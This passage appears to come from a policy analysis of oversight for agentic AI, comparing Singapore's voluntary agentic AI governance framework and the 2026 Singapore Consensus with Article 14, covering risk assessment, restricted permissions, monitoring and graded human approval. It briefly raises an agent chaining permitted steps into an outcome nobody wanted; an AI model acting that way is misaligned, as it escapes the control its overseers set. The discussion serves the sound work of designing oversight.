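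Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is specific to agents, but it is voluntary. According to Huang, it recommends that organisations assess risks beforehand, restrict what agents may do, make people accountable, and test and monitor continuously. This covers more of the preparation for an incident than Article 14 does. Huang argues that the framework still depends largely on people identifying dangerous actions in advance, so it may miss a series of permitted steps that leads to an outcome nobody wanted.

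*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document despite its name, recommends human decisions at defined points, with stricter oversight for riskier and less reversible actions. It would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if they do so separately for each kind of action, because correctly updating 10,000 addresses is little evidence that an agent can safely merge two customers' accounts.
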